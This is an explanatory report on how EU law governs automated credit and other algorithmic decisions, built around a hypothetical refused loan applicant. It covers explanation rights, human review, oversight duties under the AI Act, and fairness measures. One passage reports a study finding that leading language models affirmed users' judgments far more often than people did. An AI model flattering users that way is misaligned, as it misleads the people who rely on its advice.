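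Pires cannot move the festivals to January, so the letter does not tell her how to get a loan next time. But she can use it to argue that her yearly income would have been sufficient and only its timing counted against her. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, calls for AI that organisations can justify and criticises explanations that focus on the algorithm and ignore its social context. The second letter is open to that criticism because it clearly explains the comparison with salaried customers but does not explain why the bank should judge a festival technician by it.

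### Getting a person to look again

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the minimum safeguards when an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision. The person can obtain human intervention from the organisation, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify which.

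Levitina argues that a complaint about a machine's decision cannot logically go to another machine, so a person has to deal with it. The European regulators' guidelines require as much of this reviewer as of someone involved before the decision is made, and expect the reviewer to consider any information the customer adds. Pires, for example, could send her signed contracts for next summer.

She has no right to a different answer. The GDPR does not set out when a reviewer must change a decision, and an officer could read everything she sent and still refuse. She can demand a correction if the bank's data about her are wrong, but if the system drew a bad conclusion from correct data, she depends on the officer's judgment.

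She would have a better case if she knew how often the system misjudges people with seasonal incomes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) interprets the right to an explanation as covering any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made. It also relies on recital 71, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise errors. That reading is sensible, but the Court did not go that far in CK's case, and the bank could reply that it has never calculated the error rate for people with seasonal incomes.

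The bank must tell Pires within a month what it has done about her request, again with a possible extension. The GDPR does not require the workshop to be kept available in the meantime.

### Complaints and courts

If the bank ignores Pires or reviews her application only for show, she can complain to the data protection authority free of charge. The authority can order the bank to comply and can fine it. In June 2021 the Italian authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches, including failure to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3), as Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) report in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*.

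Pires can also sue the bank, and can claim compensation if its breach caused her damage. Neither route is likely to get her the €15,000, because the GDPR regulates how the bank handles her data but leaves it free to choose its borrowers.

A court case can also take years. CK sought an explanation for being refused a €10 contract and won in October 2019. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case then went back to Vienna.

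### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer had played a real part in the refusal, Pires could not use the GDPR's rights on automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader, covering any decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies to every use on the Act's high-risk list except critical infrastructure.

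Under Article 86, the deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In Pires's case, the bank would have to explain that an officer saw the 9% estimate before deciding, how much the estimate affected the decision and what else the officer considered. Article 86 does not give her a right to a review or to contest the result. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for solely automated decisions.

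The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act is hard to determine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

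However, the Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today will already be on the market by then. If the exemption extends to Article 86, nobody can rely on the article before December 2027, and Pires could not rely on it even then if the bank kept its system unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest.

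The wording supports this restrictive reading, although the exemption's purpose arguably does not. The recital on the exemption is mainly about sparing providers new requirements and certification for existing designs, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. Until the courts settle the question, a customer who invokes Article 86 can expect the bank to dispute that it applies. She may also not know that she can invoke it, because the duty to tell her about the system is among those that legislators postponed.

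### Stronger rights for consumers and couriers

Two newer directives give some people more rights than the GDPR does. One is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. According to Guillem Izquierdo's *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, borrowers can demand a clear explanation, express their view and request a review of both the credit assessment and its outcome. The European Parliament's summary says borrowers have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment "involves automated processing". A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign the refusal.

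Pires probably cannot use these rights. The directive protects consumers, meaning people who borrow for private purposes such as a new kitchen, and she wants the loan to refit a workshop for her business.

The Platform Work Directive gives couriers and drivers the most detailed rights. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform restricts or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply.

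If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. The GDPR's safeguards include no such duty to fix the fault behind an individual complaint.

Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that most platform workers cannot enforce this until their governments implement the directive, and that unions warn some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Even good national laws may not reach every harmful decision. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers on online marketplaces who are available for work but receive fewer and fewer invitations, and asks whether they will be able to see the platform's decisions clearly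 enough to challenge them. Unlike a courier whose account has been closed, a freelancer who has dropped from third to thirtieth place in the search results may think business is slow and not realise there is a decision to challenge.

### Rights that go unused

Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". They point out that its 1995 predecessor was easy to circumvent and that authorities rarely enforced it. A scholar they cite compares the article to Swiss cheese because its holes are so large. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a reissued 2018 study for the Council of Europe, reports that scholars had similar doubts about the right to an explanation because so many decisions are not "solely" automated.

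Since their paper appeared in 2022, the Court of Justice has strengthened Article 22 in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments. Popescu Ljungholm accepts that both rulings matter but objects that they help people only after they have been harmed, and only if they have the resources, knowledge and stamina to sue. Popescu Ljungholm argues that ethnic minorities, migrants, disabled people and people living in poverty are more likely to face automated decisions about benefits, work, housing and borders, and are least able to fight them. An explanation can add to their burden, because they have to obtain it, understand it and turn it into a legal argument.

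This is plausible, although the article does not measure who uses these rights. It relies on legal analysis and two cases, the Dutch SyRI system and a British tool for sorting visa applications, which Popescu Ljungholm acknowledges are unusually well documented. SyRI fits the argument well, because people could hardly contest a risk report that nobody had told them about. The claim that Article 22 does not require anyone to check for discrimination before using a system is correct but incomplete, because the GDPR's impact assessment is supposed to include that check.

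Figures on requests and changed decisions would help, but the GDPR does not oblige organisations to publish them, and they are easy to misread. Suppose Pires's bank refuses 10,000 applications a year, 100 customers ask for a review and officers change 30 of the decisions. The system might be wrong in 30% of refusals, or customers with strong cases might be more likely to ask. The bank could find out by having officers review 200 refusals chosen at random. If they changed 10 of these, or 5%, roughly 500 of the year's refusals were probably mistakes, and about 470 of those would never have been corrected.

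### Review as a standing duty

Lazcoz and de Hert propose treating human intervention less as an individual right and more as part of the controller's accountability, the GDPR principle that an organisation must comply with the rules and be able to prove it. The bank would have to show that its reviewers have a real effect on decisions, whether or not anyone complains. It would use the data protection impact assessment to plan the reviewers' role before using the system, and would keep evaluating that role afterwards. Levitina would extend the assessment to the reviewers themselves, including their qualifications and performance.

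At Pires's bank, for example, officers could regularly review a random sample of refusals. When they find a mistake like hers, the bank would search for other applicants with seasonal incomes and reopen their cases. A festival technician who had never heard of Article 22 could then get a loan because Pires had complained, or because the technician's own file was in the sample.

The proposal's weakness is that the bank would check itself, in an assessment it need not publish. Popescu Ljungholm wants supervisory authorities to have enough resources for real technical audits, which would make a poor assessment riskier for the bank. The individual right remains useful for the same reason. Pires knows about the festivals and has an interest in finding the mistake, while the bank may have no such interest.

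## Supervising a system in daily use

The bank's system scores applicants every day, whether or not Joana Pires complains. The AI Act divides the work of supervising it between the software firm and the bank. The firm, as the provider, must build a system that people can oversee, and the bank, as the deployer, must appoint people who are able to oversee it. Each one's work is largely wasted if the other fails to do its part.

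### What the software firm has to build

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias);
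- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

To meet the first point, the firm would have to warn the bank that it built the system mainly from the records of salaried customers. For the third, the officer's screen should show both Pires's 9% figure and what raised it to that level, which was three months without income.

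The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use them in a given case. The wording on automation bias is particularly weak, because an officer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

The firm can build some measures into the software and leave others for the bank to carry out. For example, it could instruct the bank to have an officer read the account history of anyone with an irregular income before refusing them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so the firm has considerable influence over how the bank's staff work. But it also has a commercial reason not to use that influence, because a bank that buys software to save on loan officers will not want instructions that require it to hire more.

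### What the bank has to add

The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs (normally for at least six months), and make sure any input data the bank controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

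Neither article mentions time. A court might well decide that "support" includes it, but the Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the bank decides how many people it employs for this work and how many files each gets.

Banks also have a concession, which lets them fulfil the duty to monitor a system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate work, but those rules are mainly meant to keep banks financially sound. A bank soon notices customers who fail to repay, but its losses don't include applicants like Pires, who would have repaid but was refused.

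### Two people for a face match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification. Systems of this kind identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) distinguish this from biometric verification, which only checks that people are who they claim to be, as when Pires uses a selfie to log in to her banking app.

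The deployer may not act on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium compares 50,000 visitors with a list of banned fans, and the system wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000, producing 50 false matches. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, one checker would let ten through. Requiring a second checker to confirm each match would reduce that to two, provided the checkers' mistakes are independent.

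The two checks may not be independent, because both checkers look at the same blurred picture and the second may defer to the first. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its guidance on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), distinguishes a second person who reviews the first one's decision from two people who assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. The second arrangement makes it harder for one mistake to cause another. The word "separately" in the Act seems to favour this arrangement, but the Act does not expressly forbid telling the second checker what the first concluded.

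The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception can remove the check where people need it most. Police who identify someone from recorded images still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

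### When the duties start

None of this binds Pires's bank yet, because Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Articles 14 and 26, along with other duties. The regulation entered into force six days before the two articles would have started to apply. Legislators had separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to meet that deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

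For the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption for systems already on the market covers a system's type and model, not only the copies already sold. If the software firm supplied its scoring system to one bank before December 2027, it could keep selling the same model to others afterwards without meeting Article 14, as long as it did not significantly change the design. A bank that wants a working override in 2028 should therefore require one in its contract.

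The amendment also softened the general duty to make staff competent in AI, which already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a specific level of it.

### When one link is missing

The EDPS looks at whether oversight works in practice and does not offer a legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

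Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear rules on when to do it. The software also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

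In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust grades according to schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but however expert its members were, they had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, raises the most troubling problem for the AI Act of any of the EDPS's cases. The scheme compared tax data with the income people had reported and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Competence, training and authority would not have been enough to prevent this. The Act does not mention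 the overseer's incentives, so a bank could train its officers well, give them full authority and then reward them for speed.

Supervision can also fail because of the provider. Imagine that the bank gives an officer an hour for Pires's file and full authority to lend, but the software shows only "9%, refuse". The officer sees the winter gap and the five good summers, but she cannot tell whether the score comes from the gap or from something else, such as a debt she has overlooked. Many careful people would refuse the loan to be safe.

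When such an arrangement fails, the officer is the easiest person to blame. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb damage like the crumple zone of a car, but protect the system rather than a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures are often outside the human's control and warns lawmakers against making scapegoats. The EDPS wants organisations to ask why the system and its procedures let the error through. It also insists that oversight cannot make up for a defective system, which the organisation should fix or not use.

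### A gate or a switch

The Commission's expert group distinguished people in the loop from people on the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this image with a causal test of whether the process would produce a decision without the person. The person's role is constitutive if it would not, and corrective if it would but the person can prevent or change the decision.

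A bank can hold each automated refusal until an officer approves it, or it can send refusals at six o'clock unless the officer stops them. The two arrangements can look identical on an ordinary day, but when the officer is ill, no refusals go out under the first and all of them go out under the second.

An officer who approves 300 refusals a day without thinking about them prevents no mistakes, even though the gate requires the officer's approval for every decision. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks. An analyst who never handles an individual file can meet that definition, even though the officer does not.

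Even a conscientious officer has disadvantages as an overseer. She sees files one at a time, so she may never notice that the system treats all seasonal workers alike. She is also part of the process she oversees, so she would partly be checking her own work. Over the years, the system may even shape her own sense of risk. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the hospital's warning system, and who is therefore less able to notice what that system misses.

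Their remedy is to divide oversight into layers. At the bank, the officer would watch individual decisions, an analyst would look for patterns, and someone in compliance would check that both were doing their jobs.

The distinction is useful, but the Act does not draw it as neatly. Article 14 expressly covers systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, and its overseer can disregard an output, as a loan officer does. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and they accept that one person may have both roles. They also argue that well-organised corrective oversight can protect people better than the human presence Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. That is true if the presence is a formality, but regulators and courts already ask for more than that. And Pires gets her loan on time only if somebody reads her file before the refusal takes effect, which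 an analyst studying last month's results cannot do.

A bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person genuinely decide, but under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not exempt a high-risk system from the AI Act. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a human resources manager approves the final hire.

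### Twenty-one people or five

Suppose Pires's bank decides 1,000 loan applications a day and wants an officer to read each one. At ten minutes per file, this takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour days. At two minutes per file it takes about 33 hours, or four to five people. The bank could also have officers read only some of the files:

| Files the officers read | Files a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | People |
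|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 1,000 | 10 | 167 | 21 |
| Every application | 1,000 | 2 | 33 | 4 to 5 |
| Every refusal | 300 | 10 | 50 | 6 to 7 |
| Scores close to the limit | 140 | 10 | 23 | 3 |
| A random sample | 50 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

These figures are too low, because nobody reads files attentively for eight hours. If officers review for six hours a day and spend the rest on breaks, training and phone calls, the first row rises to 28 people and the second to six.

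The bank could write "an employee reviews every application" in its brochure under either of the first two rows. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that an income figure matches a payslip, but not to work out from three years of transactions why a sound technician earns nothing in January. The EDPS makes the same point about photographs, noting that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

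The longer review may be affordable. If an officer costs the bank €50,000 a year and the bank decides applications on 250 days a year, the extra eight minutes cost a little over €3 per application. That is very little compared with a €15,000 loan, but for a phone company selling €10-a-month contracts, it would be a third of the first month's revenue.

### Choosing which files to read

A bank that does not want to pay for 21 officers can have officers review only the uncertain cases. The obvious method is to pick scores near the limit. With a limit of 6%, officers might read every file that scores between 4% and 8%, as in the fourth row of the table. Pires scored 9%, so her case would not count as uncertain and they would not read her file. The system is wrong about her because it had data on few customers like her, and a score's closeness to the limit does not measure that.

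The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to people, because many cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities and have no way to pass it on. It recommends that systems check for specific signs of trouble, such as a conflict between a welfare applicant's income records and the income they declared. The bank could have a simple rule that sends any applicant with three months without income to an officer. If 20 of the 1,000 daily applicants fit that description, reviewing them would take one officer less than three and a half hours a day. However, the bank can write such a rule only after somebody has discovered the pattern.

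The EDPS accepts sampling for large numbers of decisions, but cautions that reviewers usually see a case after the harm is done and that people outside the sample get no review. Random samples also contain few cases from small groups. A random sample of 50 files a day would include one seasonal worker on average, so collecting 200 such files would take about 200 working days. If the bank deliberately picked ten of the 20 seasonal applications each day, it would have 200 within four weeks.

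The bank could also avoid some of the harm by holding refusals overnight and drawing the sample before the letters go out. For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether someone can intervene before the decision takes effect, not how much time passes. Pires would wait until the next morning for her answer, which seems a reasonable delay.

None of these methods works if the officers have stopped paying attention. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how closely they looked. Airport security has a more direct test, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software occasionally inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a bag and afterwards tells the screener whether they caught it. The bank could likewise mix in ten old refusals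 a month that it knows were based on a wrong score. If an officer confirms eight of them, the bank learns, without harming any customer, that its review isn't working.

### The people around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between a person and a screen, which has been the focus so far. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that professionals in fields such as radiology, policing and law develop their expertise through dealing with others. If that is right, an officer's ability to oversee a scoring system develops partly through her work with other people.

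An officer who is unsure about Pires might once have asked a colleague who used to lend to theatre companies. Banks expects her to ask less often when the system gives her a precise figure. Chatbots may make this worse, since a study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. That finding doesn't cover credit scores, but it would matter if the bank gave its officers a chatbot to discuss files with.

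Officers also need contact with the developers, because finding the fault requires both the officers' knowledge of festival work and the developers' knowledge of which records they used. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work, and professionals to help collect data and monitor models.

The third relationship is with the people the decisions affect. Pires knows more about seasonal income than anyone at the bank or the firm. The EDPS also recommends that organisations keep channels open for feedback from affected people and tell them what changed as a result. At the bank, the analyst could read complaints every week and phone some of the people who wrote them.

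Banks offers a theory of oversight but does not measure how many errors oversight catches, and close colleagues can share the same prejudices. Still, the theory exposes a gap in the Act's list of personal qualities, because a competent, trained and authorised reviewer could satisfy Article 26 while working alone from home, without ever having spoken to an applicant or a developer.

### Stopping the system

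If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The bank must immediately report any "serious incident", first to the provider. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so if a scoring system unlawfully disadvantages women, that could be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

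The stop button is of little use if the person who finds a fault isn't allowed to press it. Suppose the analyst discovers that the system misjudges seasonal workers, but only the board can suspend it and the board meets in three weeks. If 20 seasonal workers apply each working day, the system will score another 300 of them before then. The bank could instead let the analyst suspend the system immediately and have the board decide later whether to restart it.

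The bank also needs people to do the work while the system is suspended. If it has kept only five officers, they can read 240 applications a day at ten minutes each, which leaves 760 unread every day. Management will be under great pressure to switch the system back on, whatever the analyst has found. Suspending it only for people with gaps in their income is much easier, because one officer can handle those 20 applications in a morning. The software has to allow such a partial suspension, and the bank should ask about that before buying it.

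Even after a suspension, Article 26 does not require the bank to review its earlier decisions, so its refusal of Pires would stand until someone reopened her file.

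## What a non-discriminatory decision is and how review changes it

The bank misjudged Joana Pires, but that alone does not make its refusal discriminatory. In law, discrimination is a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and having a seasonal income is not a protected characteristic. The refusal could still be discriminatory if the system's treatment of income gaps hurts a protected group more than others. This is quite possible, because more women than men take unpaid leave to look after a child and so have months without earnings.

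### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 21 of the Charter, reproduced in *Article 21* by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin". It also names religion, disability, age and other grounds, and "such as" means the list is not exhaustive.

The directives that apply this principle to private companies are narrower. According to LawEuro's *Scope of EU non-discrimination law*, they prohibit discrimination based on ethnic origin or sex in access to goods and services, including bank loans. They cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. A customer denied a loan for being 60 therefore has to rely on national law, which often gives broader protection.

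The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, defines two forms of discrimination. Discrimination is direct if someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. It is indirect if an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

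Suppose the bank refuses loans to everyone from a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Avoiding loans customers cannot repay is a legitimate aim, and the postcode may help a little to predict repayment. But the rule is hardly necessary if the bank could look at each applicant's income and debts instead. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, so a bank that marks people down for their ethnic origin cannot justify this by showing that its statistics are correct.

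The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi lost a case of this kind after refusing credit in 2015 to a man buying building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, so a scoring system rated him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, as AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes. Nobody looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

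The lender defended the practice on economic grounds, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In 2018 Finland's non-discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000. FIN-FSA (2020), the Finnish financial supervisor, told other banks that the ruling meant a lender may never use sex as a factor and may consider age mainly for young people.

The tribunal also claimed that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistics. That is doubtful, since incomes differ between places. The tribunal's better argument was that the lender had relied entirely on other people's behaviour.

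### Who has to prove what

Rejected applicants rarely know how a bank treats other applicants, so the directive shifts part of the burden of proof. An applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The bank must then prove that it did not discriminate. National rules may let applicants use statistics for the first step. If they show that the bank refuses 38% of applicants from a minority and 24% of others, a court may well ask the bank to explain the difference.

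But they first have to get those figures. The explanation that Pires can demand under the GDPR concerns her own data and would not show how the bank treats women in general. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see whom the employer had hired or why. But it added that a court deciding whether to presume discrimination may consider an employer's refusal to disclose anything.

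### How bias enters a system

A scoring system can inherit bias from past decisions. If the software firm builds it to predict which applicants loan officers would have approved, it will reproduce the officers' prejudices. If it predicts repayment instead, the effect is harder to foresee. If officers lent to women only when the loan was exceptionally safe, the records will show women repaying very reliably, and the system may even favour them. But there will be few such records, so its predictions for women will be less accurate.

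Bias can also reinforce itself if a system is later trained on its own decisions. *It's complicated* (2025) explains that Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers this risk separately, but only for high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market.

Another source of bias is proxies, neutral-looking facts that correlate with a protected characteristic. Deleting ethnic origin from the data does not remove its proxies, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this practice ineffective against bias.

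DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk score to choose which students to check for misuse of the grant for living away from home. It selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The score rose if a student was young, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. It did not include ethnic background, but students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be labelled high-risk, Ad Valvas reports, because they tend to live nearer to their parents after moving out. The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria came from "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification, according to DataGuidance.

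A proxy can also harm people outside the group it stands for. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could rely on the Race Equality Directive. A rule that disadvantages a postcode could likewise give a claim to every applicant who lives there.

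Finally, a system can make more mistakes about some people than about others. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, describe a delivery service that locked a Black courier out of his account because its face check did not recognise him. Such software makes more errors with groups that are rare in its training data. Lorch and Streitbörger criticise Germany's draft reform of its equal treatment law for ignoring this kind of discrimination.

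High overall accuracy can hide unequal error rates. Suppose a platform has 9,000 white couriers and 1,000 Black couriers, and its face check wrongly rejects one in 1,000 white couriers and one in 100 Black couriers. The check is right 99.8% of the time, but 10 of the 19 couriers it wrongly locks out are Black.

### Two groups of a thousand applicants

Equal error rates would solve the couriers' problem, but in lending they leave another difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, an ethnic minority, apply to the bank for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay it, compared with 600 in group B. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

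| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 80 |
| Approved in total | 760 | 620 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | about 95% | about 87% |

Whether this system is fair depends on the measure. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains four common ones, using a tool that screens job applications. For loans they would be:

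- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves the same share of each group. The system fails, with 76% in A and 62% in B.
- **Equal opportunity:** people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. The system passes, with 90% in both.
- **Predictive equality:** people who would not repay have the same chance of approval in each group. The system passes again, with 20% in both.
- **Predictive parity:** approved applicants are equally likely to repay in each group. The system fails, with 95% and 87%.

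The bank could try to correct the failures by approving 76% of group B. It would then lend to 760 people, of whom at least 160 would not repay, since only 600 in the group would. That would cost the bank money and leave those customers with debts they cannot pay.

To reach predictive parity while still approving 540 of B's good borrowers, the system could approve only 30 of the 400 people in B who would not repay. That is 7.5% of them, compared with 20% in A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

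A formula that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, and that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses, shows why this is not just bad luck with the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *g* the share of those people whom the system approves, *w* the share of the others whom it approves, and *q* the share of approved applicants who repay. Then:

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q* × *g*

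In group A, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4, and in group B it is 1.5. If *q* and *g* are the same in both groups, *w* must differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives two exceptions. The measures are compatible if both groups repay at the same rate or if the system predicts perfectly, but a bank can't count on either.

The conflict is a little less severe if the score and the decision are treated as separate outputs, as *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) does. Under suitable conditions, a bank's 9% risk score can then mean a 9% chance of default in both groups, while the approvals based on the scores have equal error rates. But the people it approves in group A would still repay more often than those it approves in group B.

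*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a measure based on how the decision affects people. For loans, equal opportunity seems the most defensible, because everyone who would repay has the same chance of getting one. But this measure takes the 800 and the 600 as given, although B's members may repay less often because employers pay them less.

The Race Equality Directive does not name any of these measures. Applicants from B could cite the approval rates of 76% and 62% as evidence of a particular disadvantage, and the bank would answer that it has to lend to people who repay. The bank would still have to show that no other workable method would disadvantage B less. It cannot safely fix the difference by applying a 6% limit to A and an 8% limit to B, because that treats individuals differently based on their origin. The directive lets member states take special measures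 to compensate for disadvantages, but it does not clearly give a bank the same freedom.

A real bank could not complete the table, because it learns whether the 1,380 people it approved repay but not whether the 620 it refused would have repaid. It can check predictive parity from its own records, but to estimate the error rates it would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

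### What a reviewer does to the figures

Suppose a loan officer then reviews the refusals. The system has wrongly refused 80 people in A and 60 in B. The officer reverses half of these refusals in A and a quarter in B, so 40 more people in A and 15 more in B get their loans. The bank now approves 760 of the 800 people in A who would repay, or 95%, and 555 of the 600 in B, or 92.5%. Before the review, the system approved 90% of these borrowers in each group, so the review created the gap of 2.5 percentage points.

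Both groups are better off with the review than without it, and abolishing it to make the figures equal again would help nobody. But when the system wrongly refuses a customer in B, the review is half as likely to correct the mistake as it is for a customer in A.

This can happen even if the officer is not prejudiced. She might correct every wrongful refusal that reaches her, but half of the wrongly refused applicants in A complain and only a quarter of those in B do. Or she might read every file. One in three refusals in A is wrong (80 of 240), compared with fewer than one in six in B (60 of 380), so after a few months she may expect fewer errors in B's files and read them faster.

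An automated tool can also influence which cases reviewers examine most closely. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated higher-risk more closely. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that when civil society groups challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But allocation affects decisions, because officials who look harder at one group will find more reasons to refuse its members. The Home Office stopped using the tool before a court could rule.

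Review can also close a gap. Suppose the system approves 90% of the good borrowers in A but only 85% of those in B, wrongly refusing 80 people in A and 90 in B. If the officer reverses a quarter of the wrongful refusals in A and half of those in B, 20 more people in A and 45 more in B get their loans. The bank then approves 92.5% of good borrowers in both groups. An officer who knows the minority's circumstances well might achieve this. An even-handed officer who reversed half of the wrongful refusals in each group would only reduce the gap from 5 points to 2.5.

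These reversal rates are invented, and only experiments and real records can show how actual reviewers behave.

### Why single files are not enough

The officer in the first example could defend every decision she made. She cannot see from a single group B file that she corrects fewer mistakes in that group, just as no one could see from a single DUO student's file how often the score picked out students with a migration background. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) warned that the draft AI Act might place "unreasonable trust in human operators" to recognise discrimination.

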